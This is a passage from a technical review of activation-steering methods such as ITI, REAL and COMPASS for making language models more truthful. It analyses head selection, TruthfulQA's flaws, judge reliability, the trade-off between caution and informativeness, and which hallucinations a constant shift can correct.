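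The comparison favoured the heads in one respect, because Genadi and colleagues searched over both the number of heads and the strength, so they could shift several heads at once. Spreading the shift over several feedforward networks did not help, though. In Llama, accuracy after the challenge was 41.5% with one shifted layer and 36.0% with four. More importantly, they did not compare heads with accurate probes to heads with inaccurate ones. Their results show that probe accuracy is a bad guide for choosing between heads and the residual stream, but not how well it works for choosing among heads.

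They also steered Gemma along a truth direction like the one in ITI. Its answers became more accurate before and after the challenge, but it was no less likely to abandon a correct answer. About a third of the 32 best heads for truth were also among the 32 best for sycophancy, so heads that work well against one kind of falsehood may not work well against another.

### Choosing heads by their effect

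Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, test ITI's assumption among heads more directly, although on mathematics problems. They instructed three models to answer without showing any working, and took the mean difference between activations before right answers and before wrong ones. They then shifted heads with the same formula as ITI, but gave each head a different score:

$$s_l^h = \left\langle W_U^\top\,\Delta p,\; Q_l^h\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h \right\rangle$$

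In the first part, $\Delta p$ records which opening tokens are more common in right answers than in wrong ones, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each token. The second part, $Q_l^h\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h$, is what shifting the head adds to the residual stream per unit of strength. A head scores high if shifting it would push the model towards the tokens that right answers tend to begin with.

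Shifting the eight heads with the highest scores raised accuracy for all nine combinations of model and dataset. ITI, which chose heads by probe accuracy, lowered it for eight of the nine. On GSM8K's school math problems, for example, Qwen3-4B got 76.2% without steering, 71.9% with ITI and 89.8% with the new selection. But this ITI baseline moved activations along the probe direction, so the choice of heads was not the only difference between the methods.

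A control experiment on harder problems tested the choice of heads. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.8% without steering and 45.0% with the selected heads shifted. Shifting eight random heads from the same layer with the same strength, each along its own mean difference, gave 41.1%. The gain evidently depended on shifting heads that influence the output, as well as on having a usable direction.

Shifting these heads had the rather specific effect of making the models start working out the problem, despite the instruction to answer directly. Right answers in this setting often began with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a mathematical symbol. This effect would help little when a model has to recall a fact, such as someone's birthday. The score also ignores what later layers do to the added vector, so Dutta and colleagues could use it only near the end of the model. Nearly all the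 heads at the top of IBM's list for LLaMA-7B are in the middle layers, where the score is of little use.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) likewise found no consistent advantage in choosing heads by how well their activations separate right from wrong. Steering random heads worked about as well on 512 reasoning problems. But reversing the direction did not reliably reverse the effect, so the directions may have been useless whichever heads were chosen. In *COMPASS*, by contrast, reversing the direction cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K from 82.9% to 46.8%.

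The same problem arises within a single activation, where a probe can rely on numbers that later layers barely respond to. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes probes restricted to directions with a large effect on later layers. Their median accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, but steering with them worked much better.

### REAL and the choice of heads for truthfulness

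The main evidence on selecting heads for truthfulness comes from Zhan and colleagues. They argue that a head may represent truth even if no flat boundary separates its activations for true and false answers, so ITI's linear probes overlook it. Their method, REAL, trains a small neural network on each head to compress its activation into eight symbols from a set of 32 while keeping true and false answers apart. It then estimates how many times more likely each sequence of symbols is for a true answer than for a false one, and ranks the heads by how well this ratio distinguishes the two.

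On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 48 heads that REAL chose had little overlap with the 48 that ITI chose. Like ITI, REAL shifts its heads along the mean difference, but it shifts higher-scoring heads more strongly. Training takes about 50 seconds per head. Training for all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-7B would take about 14 hours in sequence, but it can be run in parallel.

Zhan and colleagues report that REAL improved on ITI by 20% on average and up to 81.5%. The baseline for these percentages, and for the before-and-after scores in the paper's text, is the model steered with ITI. The table also includes the unsteered model and shows multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA.

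| Model | No steering | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 25.5% | 27.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 26.9% | 32.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 28.5% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 35.4% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6% | 36.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 30.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2% | 24.5% | 44.4% |

The 81.5% is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where REAL scored 20 points higher than ITI. ITI had lowered the model's score by almost 16 points, so REAL gained only about four points over the unsteered model. On the three smaller Llama models at the top of the table, ITI raised scores and REAL raised them more, by 8 to 12 points over no steering.

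REAL changes both the heads and the strength, but one experiment on Llama2-7B-Chat isolates the effect of the heads. Zhan and colleagues gave all 48 heads the same strength, as in ITI. REAL's heads scored about five points higher than ITI's at a strength of 1, and the two sets were within half a point of each other at 5 and 10. At 15, REAL's heads scored 36.2% and ITI's 32.1%, and at 20 the scores were 38.1% and 26.1%. For this model, then, much of the benefit of better heads was that they could be shifted further before performance suffered.

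The pattern for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was similar in written answers. An OpenAI model judged 76% of the unsteered answers truthful, compared with 57% under ITI and 81% under REAL. The share of informative answers was 23% without steering, 26% with ITI and 40% with REAL. REAL's improvement over the unsteered model was therefore mostly in informativeness.

These figures depend heavily on the judge, so comparing results within one experiment is safer than comparing them across papers. For Llama2-7B-Chat, Zhan and colleagues' judge rated 33% of unsteered answers truthful and 5% informative, and ITI raised the truthful share by 21 points. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) used a different judge and reports average ratings for the same model of 56 out of 100 for truthfulness and 26 for informativeness, to which ITI added only one and two points respectively.

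The heads that REAL found on TruthfulQA also improved accuracy on MQuAKE, whose questions require combining several facts. Llama2-7B-Chat answered 21% correctly without steering, 30% with ITI and 36% with REAL.

REAL improves on ITI's linear probes but, like ITI, ranks heads by how well their activations predict truth. Its results suggest that a better predictor finds better heads, but they do not show whether selecting heads by their effect on the output, as *COMPASS* does, would work better against hallucination.

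### Models whose heads share keys and values

Zhan and colleagues suggest that ITI fails on Qwen and Llama-3.1 because these models use grouped-query attention. An attention head compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far to set weights, then uses those weights to sum the tokens' values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values to save memory, and only their queries differ. Heads in a group therefore combine the same values, so their activations may be harder to tell apart.

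The explanation is possible, but Zhan and colleagues did not test it, and several results count against it. Each head still has its own activation and matrix $Q_l^h$, so ITI's equation applies unchanged. REAL improved all three models with shared keys and values by shifting individual heads along mean differences, so sharing does not prevent this kind of steering. Both models in the sycophancy study also share keys and values, and the researchers chose their heads by probe accuracy, as ITI does. ITI also failed to help Llama2-13B-Chat, which has separate keys and values for every head.

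Results on toxic language don't follow the expected pattern. In *LocUS*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) used ITI as a baseline for making three models less toxic. It reduced toxicity by 57% in Mistral-7B but increased it by 10% in Llama-8B, although heads share keys and values in both models. In deepseek-7b, whose heads do not share them, toxicity rose by 38%.

Newer models may also have less to gain from ITI. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests ITI on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 TruthfulQA questions. Even at the best strength, which was only 1, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 59% to 56%, a difference of three questions. Having less to gain could explain this result, but not the loss of almost 16 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

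## What the shift changes in a model's answers

Li and colleagues tested ITI on LLaMA-7B and on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups had trained to follow instructions. For Alpaca and Vicuna, they used half of the TruthfulQA questions to find the heads and directions, tested the steered model on the other half, and then swapped the halves. For LLaMA-7B, they used only 5% of the questions, about 40, to make the comparison with few-shot prompting fair, since that method is limited to the solved examples that fit in the prompt.

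In the table, the informative share is the main score divided by the truthful share, since the score is the product of the two.

| Model and method | True\*informative | Truthful | Informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 97% | 25.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the answers | 36.1% | 47.1% | 77% | 24.2% |
| LLaMA-7B, ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 89% | 25.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 100% | 32.5% |
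| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% | 96% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 99% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca, ITI | 65.1% | 66.6% | 98% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 93% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna, ITI | 74.0% | 88.6% | 84% | 38.9% |

Alpaca's true\*informative score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%, and Vicuna's rose by 22.5 points. The paper's abstract labels Alpaca's scores "truthfulness", which is a separate measure. The two measures are close for Alpaca, whose answers were nearly all informative, but differ by almost 15 points for the steered Vicuna.

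ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score by 13 points, to slightly above the 41% of the unsteered LLaMA-13B. Few-shot prompting alone scored higher and required only a longer prompt. Adding ITI to few-shot prompting raised the score by only 1.9 more points, less than the five-point standard deviation between runs that Li and colleagues report for a similar experiment.

LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice score rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%, a gain of one or two questions out of 817. Alpaca's and Vicuna's multiple-choice scores rose by four to six points, still far less than their scores for written answers did. A model can raise its score for written answers by declining to answer, which it has little chance to do on multiple-choice questions.

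### More correct answers or more caution

A steered model can become more truthful by correcting a falsehood or by replacing it with "I have no comment". In the original tests of GPT-3, practically all uninformative answers counted as truthful. If the same holds here, the increase in uninformative answers in the table shows roughly how much of the gain in truthfulness came from caution: about 8 of LLaMA-7B's 17.5 points, 9 of Vicuna's 33 and under 2 of Alpaca's 34. Most of the gain in Alpaca and Vicuna therefore came from answers that the automatic judges rated both truthful and informative.

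When LLaMA-7B already has examples in its prompt, however, caution explains nearly all of the gain in truthfulness. ITI raised the truthful share of answers by 4.0 points and the uninformative share by 3.9, though the main score still went up.

A researcher's blog post, *A mini-project for the Neel Nanda MATS track*, points out that changing a confident falsehood to "I don't know" sometimes raises the true\*informative score and sometimes doesn't. A little algebra gives the condition. Let $T$ be the truthful share, $I$ the informative share and $N$ the number of questions. One such change adds $1/N$ to $T$ and takes $1/N$ from $I$, so the score changes by

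$$\left(T + \tfrac{1}{N}\right)\left(I - \tfrac{1}{N}\right) - TI = \frac{I - T}{N} - \frac{1}{N^2}$$

With many questions, replacing a false but informative answer with "I don't know" raises the score as long as the share of informative answers, $I$, is larger than the share of truthful ones, $T$. The unsteered LLaMA-7B gives 97% informative and 32% truthful answers, so each such replacement raises its score substantially. For the steered Vicuna, with 84% and 89%, one more would lower it.

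This helps explain why the main score first rose and then fell as Li and colleagues increased the strength of the shift. A stronger shift makes the model more truthful, but it also makes the model answer more questions with "I have no comment". Li and colleagues leave the choice of strength to the user, suggesting that someone very worried about false answers turn it up unless they also need the model to be helpful.

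Part of the caution may come from the test's standard prompt, which tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain and includes an example question asking for the square root of a banana. A shift that made the model follow this instruction more closely would raise its truthfulness score without making it better at telling true from false.

The direction may also reflect caution. Bang and colleagues note that some of TruthfulQA's correct reference answers, such as "I have no comment", are in effect refusals. True answers are therefore somewhat closer to refusals on average than false answers are, and the mean difference should include some of that gap. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the same kind of answers reduced the share of informative answers even more, to 77%.

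### Reading the answers

Li and colleagues print LLaMA-7B's answers with and without ITI for one run, so readers can check what the judges counted as an improvement. In this run, the share of truthful answers rose from 31.6% to 54.5%, while the share of informative answers fell only from 96.7% to 93.3%. This result is better than the averages in the table.

On superstitions, the improvement is mostly real. The judge marked 8 of the 22 answers as newly truthful and none as newly false. Asked about smashing a mirror, the unsteered model answered that it brings seven years of bad luck, while the steered model answered that the pieces will break. Seven of the eight answers reject the superstition or state what happens instead. In the eighth, the model warns that stepping on cracks in the pavement may break your leg.

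Questions in another category describe a person who shares a first name with someone more famous and ask for the surname. The judge marked 8 of these 23 answers as newly truthful, but none gives the right name. Two decline to answer, one is just "Jennifer", and five name the same famous person as before in a longer sentence. For example, when asked about a software entrepreneur called Elon Gasper, the unsteered model answered "Elon Musk", and the steered model wrote a short biography of Musk. The biography may contain no false statements, but it doesn't answer the question.

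The count of answers that are both truthful and informative therefore overstates how often ITI elicits a correct answer. LLaMA-7B may have learned too little about Elon Gasper for ITI to elicit one about him.

ITI also made some good answers worse. When asked which company makes the objectively best razor, LLaMA-7B had no comment without steering but named Gillette with it. Steering also changed a correct answer of "United Arab Emirates" to the United States.

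### Steering caution directly

A shift can change how cautious a model is without changing what it knows. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) describes a direction that represents whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Adding it at full strength made models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it lowered the two rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The added vector is the same for every question, and at full strength it overwhelmed the difference between answerable and unanswerable ones.

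In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a similar direction changed how often Qwen3-4B abstained, whereas random vectors had no effect. The direction worked better when the researchers computed it from pairs of questions that differed in one element. Adding it in early layers often produced degenerate text.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence on 500 questions, with the option to abstain. When steered furthest towards high confidence, the model abstained on 7.0% of questions and answered 53.7% of the rest correctly. When steered furthest towards low confidence, it abstained on 66.5% and answered 59.2% of the rest correctly.

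Wrong answers fell from 43% to 14% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 50% to 20%. The extra caution removed about as many right answers as wrong ones. By TruthfulQA's rules, the model's truthfulness would have risen from 57% to 86%, while its true\*informative score would have fallen from 53% to 29%. ITI lowered informativeness far less than this, so it does more than make a model more cautious, but the truthfulness score alone would not distinguish ITI's effect from added caution.

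### Side effects on ordinary text

Li and colleagues also measured how the shift changes the models' predictions on ordinary web text, using KL divergence and cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If cross-entropy rises by $d$, the geometric mean of $p$ is multiplied by $e^{-d}$.

| Model | Cross-entropy before | Cross-entropy after | Typical probability of the correct token | KL divergence |
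|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2.16 | 2.48 | down 27% | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 2.56 | 2.92 | down 30% | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 2.63 | 3.36 | down 52% | 1.41 |

Li and colleagues describe these side effects as relatively small. That is hard to accept for Vicuna, which had the highest truthfulness but gave the correct token only about half its former probability. Still, a higher cross-entropy on web text does not show which abilities suffered, and a model could get somewhat worse at imitating web pages while remaining just as useful for answering questions.

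A model can also score high on truthfulness despite serious damage. When Li and colleagues shifted selected coordinates, 55.3% of LLaMA-7B's answers were truthful, compared with 45.1% when they shifted whole heads. But cross-entropy rose to 4.01, which corresponds to an 84% fall in the typical probability of the correct token, and only about 71% of the answers were informative.

### States that no prompt produces

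ITI's shift is large enough to move a head's activation well beyond its usual range. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt can put a model into the same internal state as steering does.

The proof begins with the finite number of prompts possible for a model with a maximum prompt length. At a given layer and token, each prompt's activation is one point in a continuous space, and the rest of the space is empty. Steering adds a vector to one of these points. The result would match another prompt's activation only if it landed exactly on another point.

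Let $\Theta$ be the model's weights, $\tilde r(\Theta)$ the steered activation for one prompt and $r'(\Theta)$ the ordinary activation for another. The squared distance between them is

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r'(\Theta) - \tilde r(\Theta) \rVert^2$$

A mean-difference vector is computed from the model's activations, so $g$ is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialization has zero probability of selecting. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which $g$ isn't zero, and use an earlier result to extend the conclusion to trained models. Someone could choose a vector that produces a natural activation at one token, but the two sequences would almost surely differ at the next.

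They also tested three small models with vectors for refusal and for an "evil" persona. An algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, one token at a time, worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they forced it to pick the nearest token each time, it mostly returned the original prompt, which produced the unsteered behaviour.

The theorem doesn't measure how abnormal a steered state is, because it holds for a shift of any size, including one too small to change a single word. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt could come to producing a steered state, and they didn't test ITI.

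A prompt can also produce similar behaviour through a different internal state. When Mishra and colleagues put 32 or 64 examples of harmful answers in the prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct began to comply with harmful requests, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. On TruthfulQA, few-shot prompting gave LLaMA-7B a higher score than ITI did. A truthful answer under ITI is therefore weak evidence about how the model computes its answers in normal use, though a prompt may well be able to produce the same answer.

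### Transfer to other questions

Li and colleagues also applied the directions and settings from TruthfulQA, unchanged, to Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (questions from trivia enthusiasts) and MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects).

| Test | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-7B with ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |

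All three scores rose, so the directions are useful beyond TruthfulQA. This is also evidence that the shift does not destroy general knowledge, at least in LLaMA-7B. But the model did not write its own answers in any of these tests. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the most plausible false answer to each question and checked whether LLaMA-7B gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one.

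Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy. On Natural Questions, the unsteered model scored below that level, and ITI raised it barely above. A score below chance suggests that the model wasn't only ignorant of the answers but preferred the false ones, perhaps because GPT-4's wording was easier to predict. ITI may have reduced that preference without giving the model better access to facts. On TriviaQA, the model already chose the true answer nine times out of ten, which left little to improve. Neither result measures how often the model would invent an answer if it had no options to choose from.

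Later evidence on related methods is mixed. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested mean-difference steering of the residual stream, using directions meant to make models state the truth when a user is wrong. On 1,024 new examples based on fact-checking data, steering did not reliably improve the choice between two answers in any of the three models tested (Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Gemma-3-27B).

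They then took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. They scored Qwen and DeepSeek by the probability of answer choices and of written continuations. Steering raised the scores for correcting a wrong user in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of them it also made the models worse when the user was right, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed. One would expect this drop if the direction simply favoured disagreement.

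Luo and colleagues also had three people rate freely written answers. When the user was wrong, steering raised the share of answers with the correct fact by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek and by under two in Qwen. Neither model got worse when the user was right. The shift can therefore correct facts in written answers, but how much it does so depends on the model, and probability-based scores did not predict the effect well.

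### TruthfulQA as a measure of hallucination

Most of ITI's gains are on TruthfulQA, so problems with the benchmark affect what the gains mean. Bang and colleagues examined the answers for which Llama-3.1-405B lost points on the multiple-choice track and estimate that over 200 of them, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. The track scores each answer by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens, so an answer can lose because the model would have phrased it differently.

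Some reference answers are also wrong, outdated or too literal. TruthfulQA lists recreational cannabis use as illegal in all Asian countries, which was untrue for a time after Thailand decriminalized it. Its answer to what "WIKI" stands for is that it doesn't stand for anything, so a model that explains the word's Hawaiian origin gets no credit.

Written answers avoid these problems only if the judge is reliable. Some of its verdicts on the printed LLaMA-7B answers are odd. It accepted "Auckland is the capital of New Zealand". It also marked the University of Cape Town as true when the unsteered model gave it in a full sentence, but as false when the steered model gave only the name. OpenAI has since withdrawn the GPT-3 model that the original judge was based on, so newer studies have to use other judges.

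*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) compared replacement judges with human ratings. The best judge agreed with people on truthfulness considerably better than multiple-choice scores did. Agreement on informativeness was very low for models trained to follow instructions, partly because those models gave so few uninformative answers. The informative half of the true\*informative score may therefore be unreliable for current chat models.

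In their human ratings, the version of Llama-3-70B without instruction training also scored as more truthful in Spanish than in English because it declined to answer more often, not because it had learned more facts in Spanish. It gave truthful answers to 58% of questions in Spanish and 36% in English, but only 67% of its Spanish answers were informative, compared with 98% in English.

Critics have also found shortcuts in the answer choices. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) describes a simple decision tree that could in theory get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Often, several false options are paraphrases of each other, and since only one option can be right, a test-taker can rule them all out. The benchmark's creators responded with the two-option version. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that models score similarly on both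 versions and concludes that past results are probably valid.

This shortcut should matter little for ITI, because a model can use it only when it sees the options side by side, and Li and colleagues computed the probability of each answer separately. A shortcut in the wording of individual answers is more worrying, because ITI uses those answers to choose which attention heads to shift and in which directions.

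In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found such a shortcut in the revised version. They gave a simple classifier six surface features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negations, but not the question. It told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, which fell to 62.5% without the negation count. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

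The questions are about misconceptions, so the right answer is often "no". But a probe trained on these answers can reach well over 60% accuracy by detecting negation and length. ITI's best probe reached 83.3% on a larger set of reference answers, and some of that accuracy may also come from negation and length. If so, the mean difference could push a model partly towards denial, which works well on TruthfulQA but would work poorly elsewhere.

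Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the shortcut and released the remaining 476, on which the six features predict the true answer little better than chance. They also wrote test questions in which the false answer has the features of a typical true one. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B got 27% of these right after training on the full benchmark and 45% after training on the cleaned one. Both figures are below chance, so the cleaning reduced the problem but did not remove it. Fitting ITI's directions on the cleaned pairs would be a simple way to test how much the directions depend on wording.

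Even a perfect version of TruthfulQA would mainly measure whether a model repeats misconceptions. To measure how often models invent facts, Bang and colleagues generate questions about details from Wikipedia and count refusals, wrong answers and right answers separately. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 83% of these questions, answered 9% correctly and got about 8% wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 14%, answered 13% correctly and got about 73% wrong. If we count every attempted answer as informative, the true\*informative score would be about 16% for Llama and 23% for Qwen, even though Qwen invented far more.

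## Which hallucinations the shift corrects

ITI adds the same vector whatever the question, but the right answer differs from one question to the next. The vector therefore cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. Suppose a user asks for the birthdays of many people about whom the model has learned nothing. The steered answer $A$ depends only on the question, the model and the vector. If the true birthday $B$ is equally likely to be any day of the year and has no connection with those three things, then

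$$P(A = B) = \sum_{d=1}^{365} P(A = d)\cdot\frac{1}{365} \le \frac{1}{365}$$

This limit holds for every direction and every strength. The probability falls below 1/365 if the model sometimes declines to give a date.

When the model has stored the relevant facts, one vector can help with many questions if the errors have a common cause. For instance, a shift away from repeating popular beliefs could lead the model to answer "the pieces break" to the mirror question and "nothing happens" to the watermelon seed question, because it already has both answers.

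The limit on what a constant shift can correct is also looser for most questions than for birthdays. If the most common answer to questions about oceans is the Pacific, a shift that favours "Pacific" will get some of them right even when the model doesn't know the answer. A constant shift should therefore correct few, though possibly some, of the errors caused by missing facts.

A shift can also reduce hallucination by making the model decline to answer. But a constant push towards caution affects questions the model could have answered too, as it did when researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards low confidence.

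In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) reviews 116 works and concludes that researchers must separately measure factual correctness, informativeness and the share of questions answered. Researchers have to count right answers to find out whether a shift brings out stored facts.

### What it means for a model to know an answer

Li and colleagues supported the idea of hidden knowledge with a gap of about 40 percentage points on TruthfulQA between the accuracy of a probe on LLaMA-7B's activations and the accuracy of the model's written answers. These accuracies are hard to compare because the probe only has to classify a given answer as true or false, which it can do correctly half the time by guessing, while a model writing its own answer has far more ways to be wrong. The gap by itself therefore doesn't show that the model encodes many correct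 answers it does not state.

A gap can therefore appear even if the model hides nothing. Suppose the model knows a share $k$ of the answers, always states them, and gets everything else wrong. Suppose also that the probe detects what the model knows and guesses the rest. Then

$$\text{gap} = \left[k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k)\right] - k = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k)$$

With $k$ at 20%, the probe scores 60% and the written answers 20%, a gap of 40 points. ITI's best probe scored 83.3%, which corresponds to a $k$ of two thirds and a gap of about 17 points, so guessing might explain somewhat less than half of the gap that Li and colleagues report.

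Hidden knowledge is only one possible explanation for the rest. Recognizing a right answer that someone else has written may be easier than producing it. The probe also learned from thousands of labelled answers and may use clues such as negation and length.

A fairer comparison gives the probe and the model the same options. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, trained a small neural network on the residual stream of three 7-billion-parameter chat models. For each option in a multiple-choice question, the network predicts how far the model's probability is from what it should be, and CORAL corrects the probability by that amount. CORAL leaves the activations unchanged, so it isn't steering in the sense used for ITI.

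On MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, CORAL was only one to three points more accurate than the models with few-shot prompts. On RACE, which asks about a passage in the prompt, it was 13 to 17 points more accurate. So these models' activations contained little extra information about facts but a good deal about the passages. The gain on RACE doesn't necessarily reflect hidden understanding, though, because CORAL's network may have learned to correct for the way probability scores penalize unusual wording.

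Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, use a test of knowledge that involves no probe. They ask the model the same question five times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count how often the right answer appears:

| Right answers out of five | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model does not know the answer |
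| 1 to 3 | The model considers it among other answers |
| 4 or 5 | The model knows the answer |

Five samples give only a rough measure. If the model produces the right answer with probability $p$ each time, the chance that it passes as knowing the answer is

$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

This is 74% for $p = 0.8$ and 19% for $p = 0.5$. A model that gives the right answer one time in ten has a 59% chance of never giving it in five attempts, which would make it appear not to know the answer.

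The test also defines knowledge by the model's answers to plain questions. If a model is asked what happens when a mirror breaks and answers "seven years of bad luck" all five times, the test classifies it as lacking this knowledge. Yet the true answer may well be in its training text, and superstitions like this were among the errors that ITI corrected best. The test is therefore better suited to ordinary trivia than to common misconceptions.

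### Shifting Llama-2-7B on known answers

Simhi and colleagues kept only the questions that Llama-2-7B answered correctly four or five times. To study hallucination on these questions, they created two situations in which the model still goes wrong.

In the closed-book setting, the model answers TriviaQA questions from memory. The prompt begins with three questions and false answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. Given this prompt, Llama-2-7B answered that the English king buried in Worcester Cathedral is Henry VIII, although it could otherwise give the correct answer, King John. The prompt labels the false answers "wrong answer" and ends with the same label, so the model was arguably following the prompt, and correcting this error is not quite the same as correcting a spontaneous one.

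In the open-book setting, the prompt contains a passage with an altered fact, and the model should answer from the passage. In one passage, human cells have 2 chromosomes in total. The right answer is "2", and the model hallucinates if it ranks "46" higher. This measures faithfulness to the prompt, so the right answer is factually false.

Simhi and colleagues built each test set so that half the questions produced errors. They computed the mean difference between activations from good and bad cases and added five times that difference in selected parts of the model. The perplexities in the table are for the open-book vectors, measured on ordinary text from Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so a higher number means worse predictions.

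| What they shifted | Open-book, ranks the passage's answer higher | Open-book, writes it | Closed-book, writes the right answer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% | 8.3% | 49.4% | 8.4 |
| Whole attention layers | 65.3% | 23.0% | 57.0% | 9.0 |
| Individual heads | 50.9% | 11.2% | 51.4% | 8.6 |
| Feedforward networks | 51.1% | 12.4% | 50.1% | 9.8 |
| Residual stream | 81.3% | 0.5% | 13.9% | 2,465 |

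Shifting the combined output of whole attention layers worked best. It nearly tripled the share of questions for which the model wrote the answer given in the passage. In the closed-book setting, it added 7.6 points. The model initially answered half of the questions wrong, so the net gain equals correcting about 15% of those errors.

Shifting individual heads, the method closest to ITI, changed the closed-book result by only two points, about as much as results varied between runs. But the shift may have been too weak, because the researchers used the same strength in every part of the model, and 50 heads are a small part of it compared with five whole attention layers.

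Rankings can be misleading. Shifting the residual stream made the model rank the passage's answer above the remembered one 81% of the time, but the model wrote the passage's answer only 0.5% of the time. Some of its outputs were a single word repeated, such as "The The The". If "2" is the 300th most likely token and "46" the 900th, the model passes the ranking test even though it will write neither. Multiple-choice scores have a similar weakness because they compare only the listed options.

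The choice of direction mattered less here than in the original ITI experiments. When Simhi and colleagues replaced the mean difference with a classifier's direction of the same length, the results were similar overall, though slightly better with the classifier.

### Measuring before the model answers

ITI measures its directions after an answer but applies them before one. Simhi and colleagues also tested whether this difference matters. In the open-book setting, they computed one set of vectors after the answer and another at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins.

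The two sets of vectors were equally good at changing which answer the model ranked higher. But the vectors from before the answer made the model write the passage's answer more often and did less damage to its predictions on ordinary text.

This makes sense because activations taken after the answer reflect the fact that the text now ends in "2" or "46". A classifier could use them to tell good cases from bad ones with over 90% accuracy in most layers, but it was partly detecting the answer itself. Classification was harder before the answer, but any difference between the two groups had to come from the model's state as it was about to choose. A vector that represents this state is more likely to affect the choice.

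Simhi and colleagues made this comparison only in the open-book setting, on one model. They also found that classifiers trained in one setting did poorly in the other. A model's internal state before it ignores a passage seems to differ from its state before it answers wrongly from memory, so a vector made for one kind of hallucination may not help with the other.

### Known and missing answers compared

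The Llama-2-7B experiments left out questions that the model could not answer, so they do not test whether a shift would have failed on those. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of a shift on questions the model could and could not answer, using Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

A stricter version of the sampling test counts a model as knowing an answer if it gives that answer in all six attempts, and as lacking it if it never gives it. On TriviaQA, the models knew about two thirds of the answers and lacked about 30%. On Natural Questions, they knew about a third and lacked over 60%. Few questions fell in between, and most classifications stayed the same when settings such as the sampling randomness or the number of attempts were changed.

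Simhi and colleagues produced errors on known answers by rewording the prompt, without including any false examples. Some prompts asked for help with a tricky question. Others demanded accuracy, and even these caused errors. When instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Depending on the model and prompt, 4 to 6% of the known answers became wrong on TriviaQA, and 7 to 14% on Natural Questions.

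The researchers then steered the model much as ITI does, shifting 48 heads along the mean difference. The table gives the share of wrong TriviaQA answers that became right, with ranges across four kinds of prompt.

| Model | Answer missing | Answer known |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.7–6.6% | 18.1–21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7–7.5% | 13.4–16.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.2–7.4% | 13.6–18.5% |

Steering corrected errors on known answers about two to four times as often as errors on unknown ones. The argument about constant vectors predicts this difference, and added caution cannot explain it because the table counts right answers. The results also show that shifting selected heads can work on Llama-3.1-8B, although ITI lowered the TruthfulQA scores of the instruction-trained version.

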